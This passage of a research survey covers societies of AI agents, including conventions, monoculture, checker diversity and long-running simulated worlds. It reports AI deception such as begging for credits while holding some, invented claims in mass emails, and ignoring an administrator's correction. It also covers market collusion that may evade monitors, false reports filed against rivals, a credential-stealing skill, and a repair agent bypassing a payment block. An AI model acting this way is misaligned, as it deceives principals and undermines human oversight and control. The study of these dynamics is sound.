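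The group could favour one letter even when individual agents did not. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 51% of the time in their first meeting, consistent with no preference. But their choices after two failures were not symmetric. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. By the third meeting, this difference had tilted the population towards M. Testing single agents without any history would not have revealed the bias.

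Ashery and colleagues then added a committed minority of agents that always used the other letter. The share needed to convert the whole population ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% was a single agent in a population of 48. In one Llama 3.1 population, the agents abandoned the weaker letter without any committed minority.

If agents in a market behaved like this, a few hostile ones could change a useful custom, such as quoting prices per bearing rather than per box, and a few well-behaved ones could correct a bad custom. But the models in this experiment are old, each population used copies of one model, and there are more reasons to keep a real custom than to keep choosing a particular letter.

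Mixing models doesn't reliably prevent convergence. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that mixing models restored some variety of ideas in groups where certain agents had authority over others. But in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), the variety in long conversations between different models did not exceed the range seen with single model families, though only three runs mixed models.

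### When a better shared model makes everyone worse off

Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can do harm even if that algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved this for firms that hire from the same pool of candidates, and the same can happen when firms choose suppliers.

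Suppose two manufacturers each need one supplier, and each of three suppliers can serve only one of them. The best supplier is worth $10,000 to a manufacturer, the middle one $2,000 and the worst nothing. The manufacturers choose in random order. Each has its own agent, which ranks the suppliers correctly 70% of the time and otherwise puts them in reverse order. The two agents' errors are independent. Both manufacturers could instead use a shared model that ranks the suppliers correctly 80% of the time and also reverses them when it is wrong. On average, a manufacturer gains the following:

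| | Other manufacturer uses its own agent | Other manufacturer uses the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Uses its own agent | $5,130 | $4,820 |
| Uses the shared model | $5,820 | $5,000 |

Each manufacturer does better with the shared model, whatever the other does. But if both adopt it, each gets $5,000, less than the $5,130 they would get with their own agents. The shared ranking is wrong 20% of the time, and then neither manufacturer picks the best supplier. With separate agents, both miss the best supplier only when both agents are wrong, which happens 9% of the time.

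This happens only if the shared model is better, but not too much better. If it were right more than about 83% of the time, both manufacturers would gain from sharing it.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem has two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either ranking must be better on average than its second choice. And the firm that chooses second must do better when the first firm ranks less accurately. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the firms' own evaluations are, there is a more accurate shared algorithm that both firms would adopt, even though they would do better in total if each used its own evaluations.

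The losses in the examples are small. In one case with three candidates, the firms' combined result was about 4% worse. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's result was 0.551 instead of 0.552. The conditions also don't always hold. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and under others it can help.

### The case for uniformity

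Some tasks need agents to behave alike, as the two driving agents with incompatible conventions showed. The purchasing and sales agents should use the same units and message formats, whatever models they run on.

Using one model also takes less work than maintaining several. A company that uses five models has to test five sets of updates and protect five systems. With one model, a single correction reaches every agent, but a faulty update does too.

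One good model can also be more accurate than a vote among several weaker ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so that answer often won the vote.

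Critics of monoculture also worry that a shared algorithm could exclude the same people everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each firm had ranked applicants independently at random. Hedden and Raghavan reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that the number of jobs stays the same, so a shared algorithm changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. They add that bias may be easier to find and remove in one algorithm than in many.

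Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a shared algorithm can use diverse information. In their hiring simulations, firms did worst with one ordinary shared algorithm, better with separate ones, and best with a shared algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates. Averaging let every decision draw on everything the firms knew. They acknowledge that this may be impractical, since someone has to pay for the separate estimates. Such a system would also give attackers a single target.

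The objection to monoculture they find most compelling is that it discourages exploration. Suppose a good supplier delivers its first two orders late. If every purchasing agent sees the same record and picks the supplier that looks best, none of them may ever try that supplier again. In their simulations of 1,000 choices between two options, society identified the better option more often when separate groups kept their results to themselves. This benefit comes from the groups having different information, so it doesn't require different models. But each group has less experience to draw on when it chooses.

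### When diversity helps and when it adds noise

Adding weaker agents to a majority vote can make it less accurate, even if their errors are independent. Suppose a checker is right 90% of the time. If it votes with two others that are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 93% of the time. If the other two are right only 70% of the time, the majority is right 87% of the time, which is worse than the first checker alone. In general, the odds that each added agent is right have to exceed the square root of the best agent's odds. Here the best agent's odds are 9 to 1, so the others need odds better than 3 to 1, or an accuracy above 75%. If the agents share errors, the others have to be even more accurate.

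Weaker agents are more useful when something other than a vote can identify the best answer. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) derives a threshold for how good the selection has to be before diversity helps rather than hurts. In its tests, adding a much weaker model to a strong team improved results, probably because a good judge could use the weaker model's occasional better answers and ignore the rest. When a model instead merged all the answers into one, the merged answer lost to a single model's answer more than 80% of the time.

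It is hard to choose the right model for each question without a way to check the answers. On one benchmark in Chen's study, the best of 15 models was right 85% of the time. Picking a model with the correct answer whenever there was one would have raised this to 97%. On an easier set of questions, Chen tried four ways of predicting from the question which model to use, but none did reliably better than always using the best model. Diversity is therefore most useful where an agent can test an answer, for example by running a program or comparing a price with a signed order.

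Studies that favour diversity often use a weaker baseline. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found that two diverse agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. They explain this with a model in which each new source of evidence recovers a share α of the information still missing, so K sources leave a fraction (1 − α)^K missing. If α is 0.3, two separate sources leave 49% missing, while 16 copies that count as 1.4 sources leave 61%. However, the language models tested were small, and one of the main comparisons measures a mixture of three models against their average rather than the best of the three.

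Giving agents different personas also helped in some of their tests. When eight agents debated school maths problems, it raised accuracy from 75% to 86%, but with two agents accuracy fell slightly.

Diversity has another drawback when any checker can stop a payment. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faulty invoices and wrongly flag 5% of good ones. If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.7 for both kinds of error, 7.3% of faulty invoices get through and the checkers hold up 6.4% of good ones. If r is zero, only 1% of faulty invoices get through, but the checkers hold up almost 10% of good ones. More diverse checkers are worth having if a bad payment costs much more than a delay.

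Choosing a better voting rule can reduce losses more than accounting for correlated errors. Li and Hai compared simple majority voting with rules that set the number of votes needed for approval according to how harmful each kind of mistake is. These rules reduced losses by about 13%, even when that number was calculated as if errors were independent. Accounting for the correlations reduced the remaining losses by about another 3%.

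A buyer that wants diverse checkers should choose them by their errors, not by their brand or overall score. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) found that the strongest models were often the most alike, and that teams chosen for different errors as well as quality did better than teams chosen for quality alone. The manufacturer could test several models on old invoices with known mistakes, keep the best one, and add the model that catches the most mistakes the first one missed without flagging too many good invoices. If the best model misses only 20 invoices, the manufacturer has only those 20 cases for comparing how well the other models cover its errors, so it should use as many old invoices as it can and repeat the test when either model changes.

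## How the conditions work together in long-running agent societies

Most experiments described so far test one condition at a time, in tasks that last minutes or hours. A society that runs for weeks needs all five conditions at once, and its agents have time to build up memories, alliances and grudges. Few such societies exist, and in most, nobody varied the rules while keeping the agents the same. The longest-running cases therefore show what can happen, but shorter experiments give better evidence of how rules affect the outcome.

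### Five worlds with the same rules

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns, each with ten agents, for 15 days. They work for Emergence AI, which according to Verdict builds agents and the software that coordinates them for businesses. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that agent societies need testing and control.

Each agent had a role, a memory, more than 120 tools and an energy supply it had to maintain to stay alive. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, and agents could add new ones if 70% of voters agreed. Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth mixed all four models. Crimes here are completed thefts, punches and acts of arson. The figure for Grok comes from Fortune (2026).

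| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose steadily throughout | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237, levelling off after a fast start | 15 |

The GPT-5-mini agents mostly kept the rules, but they did not coordinate and all died, so a peaceful society can still fail.

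The Claude world was the most orderly, but it also had the most verified deceptions. Akkil and colleagues compared what agents said with their account balances and found 18 cases in which a Claude agent begged for credits and claimed to have none when it still had some. The Claude agents also voted yes 98% of the time, so their 58 proposals met little opposition.

In the mixed world, Grok agents broke the rules in 0.4% of their actions, compared with 4.6% in their own world. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the influence of better-behaved neighbours, though Grok agents may also have had less to retaliate against. Copies of one model can differ widely, as two of the three Gemini agents committed 114 and 102 crimes while the third committed 3. The two Claude agents committed 3 crimes between them in 8,168 actions, which is too few to show that the other agents had made them behave worse.

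Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times and saw the same broad outcomes, but their detailed figures come from one run of each. For most companies, they used a cheaper model instead of the best one, and newer models have since replaced all the models they tested. Because every world had the same rules, the study shows how much the model matters under those rules but not how the rules affected the outcomes.

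The rules on theft and voting show the difference between stating a rule and enforcing it. The ban on theft existed only as text, in the constitution, the agents' instructions and the description of the theft tool, and the software still let agents steal. But agents could vote only at the town hall, because the software rejected votes from anywhere else. Akkil and colleagues recommend this kind of software check for dangerous actions, but did not run a world in which the software blocked theft.

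### More than a year in the AI Village

The AI Village, where four agents once spent days looking for a contact list that never existed, has run for much longer and with fewer rules. It began in April 2025 with four agents working two hours a day. By June 2026 it had run for more than 430 days, according to AI Digest's *Village Echoes*, and Asterisk describes 27 agents working eight hours a day. The organisers set a new open-ended goal every few weeks and add many of the rules only after something goes wrong.

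In late 2025, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to promote their projects, most of which contained invented claims about charity partnerships or users. Only dozens reached anyone, because the other addresses didn't exist. Tekofsky reports that the organisers responded to this and similar incidents by telling the agents not to send unsolicited messages. When the agents later raised money for Doctors Without Borders, they put more effort into proving that the campaign was genuine than into reaching donors, partly because of rules against contacting strangers. The written rule seems to have worked, but the agents were also newer models and had little to gain by breaking it.

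Corrections from people were less reliable. In a game where agents had to find a saboteur, a technical fault made one agent, Claude Code, look suspicious, and the others voted it out. The next day an administrator explained the fault. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". The agents treated the administrator's correction as one more message to weigh. If the game's software had let the administrator cancel the vote, the correction would not have depended on the agents accepting it.

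Adding rules and procedures can also get in the way of the work. Asterisk describes an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall in which agents wrote a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy.

The village's models, working hours and human involvement have all changed over time, so it is not a controlled experiment. Agents from late 2025 did much better than those from early 2025, probably more because of better models than better rules. In a few trials, one agent working alone was usually about as effective as the whole village.

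### A malicious add-on among OpenClaw agents

OpenClaw is an open-source program that runs an agent continuously on its user's computer. Users extend it with "skills", add-ons written largely as plain-language instructions. In January 2026, many of these agents began joining Moltbook, a discussion site for agents, and dozens of similar sites soon followed.

*When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (Chen, Guan et al., 2026) followed several of these communities for a month, including Moltbook, which had about 168,000 registered agents. One agent discovered that a skill presented as a weather tool was stealing credentials, and within 24 hours other agents had built tools to verify skills. When another agent leaked its operator's private information in retaliation, others condemned it, proposed better ways to isolate secrets and imposed sanctions without any central authority.

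*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) similarly found that posts with risky instructions were more likely to draw replies that enforced norms. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) adds that the two platforms' design documents did not call for this enforcement.

The behaviour is not entirely spontaneous, though. *Form Without Function* (2026) points out that agents with the Moltbook skill fetch a file from the site every 30 minutes and follow its instructions, which include advice to "be the friend who shows up". People may also have written some of the posts. Chen and colleagues took part in the communities they studied, and only one person coded the observations.

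It is also unclear whether the new tools made anyone safer. The agents had responded quickly to one malicious skill, but *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found months later that three dedicated security scanners often disagreed about which skills were dangerous. In OpenClaw's public skill registry, which had nearly doubled in size in 91 days, the scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three covered (38%).

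### Rules in the prompt and rules with penalties

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared stated and enforced rules directly. They simulated a market in which two agents, each acting as a firm, repeatedly chose how much of two products to make. The firms could not communicate, but they could still collude if each left one product to the other. An earlier study with a similar set-up had found this kind of collusion over 50 rounds.

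There were 90 runs under each of three conditions:

- no rules against collusion
- a written ban in each agent's prompt
- a public set of rules with automatic penalties

In the enforced version, ordinary software monitored the firms' output for signs of collusion, such as high specialisation. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35% to 100% of the round's profit, and suspended it as a last resort. Firms that returned to competing could earn credits that reduced their penalties.

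Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44% of those with a written ban and 6% of those with enforcement. With GPT-5 Mini in both firms, average collusion was higher under the written ban than without rules.

The logic of the penalties is simple. If collusion earns a firm an extra G, the chance of detection is q and the penalty is S, the firm does better to compete when

q × S ≥ G.

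Suppose two bearing suppliers' sales agents each gain $1,000 a week by dividing customers between them, and a marketplace detects this 20% of the time. The penalty for each agent has to be at least $5,000 to cancel the expected gain. If the marketplace can't detect the collusion at all, no penalty is large enough.

The result probably overstates how much enforcement achieves. The software penalised much the same patterns that the experiment used to measure collusion, so firms could have learned to avoid those patterns while still restricting competition in other ways. Agents under enforcement also received a notice each round about their status and how to improve it, so they had more information as well as stronger incentives. Penalties were frequent, at nearly five fines per run, so the threat of a fine was not enough on its own to deter firms.

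Written rules sometimes work. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) gave six agents ten tokens each per round to keep or put into a shared pool, which the experimenters multiplied and divided equally. In some of the 40-turn games, the agents voted on their own rules. In others, they received rules that an automatic search had found beforehand, such as "contribute 10 tokens each round" and an instruction to punish anyone who held back. The scores below combine productivity, survival and harm, and the maximum is about 0.60.

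| Multiplier on the pool | No rules | Rules the agents voted for | Rules from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The rules found by the search were designed for a multiplier of 1.5, and with that multiplier they worked best of the three arrangements. At 0.75, every ten tokens in the pool became 7.5, but the rules still made agents contribute, and they became the worst of the three. The agents that voted could see the multiplier and chose rules to suit it.

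A written rule can change behaviour a great deal, at least when it is a specific command and requires agents to punish one another. To follow a general ban on collusion, an agent must recognise the forbidden pattern and give up profit, and it faces no penalty if it doesn't.

Niranjani and colleagues also report that in 30 runs, agents writing their own rules never proposed that members pay to punish others, though they proposed milder sanctions, such as a 5% penalty for low contributions. *PAVE*, a 2026 paper on rule-breaking by agents, describes an earlier experiment in which agents could choose between a group that punished free-riders and one that did not. According to *PAVE*, agents based on reasoning models chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the group with punishment and cooperated.

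### When agents abuse the rules

Enforcement gives agents a new way to harm their competitors. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated a social network, a market for chatbots and a fishery over 15 rounds, with 4 to 64 agents. Half the agents in each population were badly behaved. Some of these were instructed to win by any means, while others had only been trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations.

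Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and at first every report led to the target's removal. In the social network and the chatbot market, agents with the bad training filed many false reports against competitors, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the same kind of agent reported mostly real violations, probably because it lost fish when others took too many.

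Checking each report with a small language model helped, but someone has to pay for the checks. Ye and Steinhardt's most consistent solution gives each agent a reputation as a reporter:

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f)),

where v is the number of its reports that proved valid, f is the number that proved false and k sets the severity. A newcomer starts at 0.67. With k = 3, an agent with ten valid reports and two false ones has a reputation of 12/22, or 0.55. Two more false reports reduce it to 12/43, or 0.28. Reports from agents with low reputations count for less, so several may be needed to trigger a check. An agent therefore can't offset a steady stream of false accusations with a steady stream of true ones.

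This method ranked first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent, and in eight it used fewer resources than checking every report. Removing any agent that filed a false report worked better against the most aggressive agents, but in one setting it did worse than chance because it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake.

### When a better model makes a rule unnecessary

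Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, asked whether a struggling group needs better models or better rules. In one task, 16 clues together identified the correct one of 12 possible answers. Four agents each copied four clues into records, software checked the records against the original clues, and a final agent saw all the valid records. With this arrangement, a small Llama model was 58 percentage points more accurate than a Llama model almost nine times as large, given the same clues and number of calls. With three agents that received only two clues each, the small model's accuracy was 26%, because reasoning could not supply the missing clues.

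Han also simulated agents that sometimes misreported their knowledge for private gain. Inspecting 10% of reports doubled the group's accuracy, from 27% to 54%. But when inspections could not reveal whether a report was false, penalties of any size made no difference, as the formula for collusion implies. These agents were simple programs. When Han put language models in the same role, the models reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so the test could not show whether inspections would deter a dishonest model.

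Some rules became unnecessary with stronger models. In three other tasks, DeepSeek V3.2 did much better when rules organised the information for it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better because it could organise the raw material itself. There were only ten trials of each kind, and the tasks were artificial. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a stronger model can organise information it already has but cannot replace a rule that gives it access to information held by another agent.

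### Models, institutions or the agents' own norms

People who study these societies disagree about the main source of order.

One view is that stability comes from well-behaved models. The most striking evidence is from Emergence AI's worlds, where the same rules produced a peaceful town with one model and a dead town with another. This approach is also practical, because a developer can improve a model once and benefit every society that uses it. But a company can't choose the models its trading partners use, and a model that behaves well in most respects can still collude just by pursuing the profit its principal asked for.

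Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that training can't guarantee how a model will behave under new pressures, so designed institutions should make good conduct the most rewarding choice. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) goes further and counts a network of agents as a society only if it has shared rules. The main objection is that designers make mistakes too. Their rules can stay in force after the conditions they were written for have changed, as in the game with the shared pool, or be used as weapons, as in the social network. Rules also can't help agents that are too disorganised to use them, like those in the GPT-5-mini world.

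Others expect agents to develop norms themselves, and in open environments there may be little alternative. The OpenClaw agents reacted to a malicious skill within a day, and agents that wrote their own rules adapted when the multiplier changed. However, the agents in the AI Village used their shared judgement to overrule a person who was right. Tests of emergent conventions also showed that a group can settle on a habit for no good reason, and agents may avoid rules that would restrain them.

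Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested six combinations of models under all three conditions of the market experiment, which allows a rough comparison between the effects of models and institutions. Without rules, the combinations differed by at most 0.8 points on a collusion scale from 0 to 4. Enforcement reduced collusion by 0.9 to 1.7 points in every combination, so it mattered more than the choice of model. Yet models closely related to the same three behaved very differently from one another in Emergence AI's towns, probably because the market gave every agent the same narrow goal and few possible actions, while the towns left much more to the model. If so, designed rules should have the most influence over narrow, repeated dealings such as purchasing, and the model's character should matter more in open-ended work.

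### Where the conditions conflict

Suppose the manufacturer applies all five conditions to its purchasing chain. Some of them will get in each other's way.

Sending every message and payment through one hub creates a single record, which makes failures easier to trace, and gives the manager one place to stop everything. But if the hub is unavailable 1% of the time, purchasing stops for about 88 hours a year. A mistake at the hub also spreads further than a worker's mistake. Two hubs that fail independently would both be down for less than an hour a year, but each might approve a $42,000 payment from the same $50,000 budget before they compare totals. Giving each hub half the budget would prevent that, but then neither could make the $42,000 payment. A better compromise is a standby hub that takes over only when the first fails, as long as it has an up-to-date copy of the record.

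Checking takes time, and the delay can add to its cost. Under the checking rule, if an error costs $20 and a check costs $1, the purchasing agent checks any quote whose chance of being right is below 0.95. If the check takes an hour, and there is a 10% chance that a $20 discount expires in that time, the delay adds $2 to the expected cost of the check. The threshold drops to 1 − 3/20, or 0.85, so the purchasing agent would no longer check a search agent with an estimated reliability of 0.9. A dishonest sales agent could exploit this by attaching a short deadline to every offer. The manufacturer could respond by always checking before an irreversible payment, however urgent the offer, though it would lose some real discounts.

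Mixing models reduces shared errors but makes the chain harder to test. If each of the chain's five agents could run on any of three models, there would be 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and an update to one model would affect 211 of them. Grok agents behaved so differently in the mixed world that testing each model separately would probably not be enough. The manufacturer can keep most of the benefit with far fewer combinations by requiring different models only where one agent checks another, as the price-checking agent does for the search agent. It can't control which model a supplier's sales agent uses, so it still has to test its own agents against several kinds of sales agent.

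Trust can also reduce diversity. A supplier with a long clean record needs fewer checks, so dealing with it takes less work than dealing with an equally good newcomer. If every buyer follows the same shared record, most orders may go to one supplier, and a fault in its sales agent would then affect everyone. Reserving a small share of low-value orders for newcomers would keep alternatives available, but buyers would have to do more checks and would probably get more bad quotes.

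Self-repair can undo a restriction, as in the example of the delivery company. Suppose the manager blocks payments to a supplier that issued a false invoice, and a repair agent sends the money through a second payment company. To prevent this, the block has to cover every payment route, and the error message should show that the block is deliberate and who can lift it. The repair agent could still look for another supplier, which would keep the factory running without undoing the restriction. If no other supplier makes the part, the repair agent should leave the manager to choose between stopping the production line and paying a supplier under suspicion.
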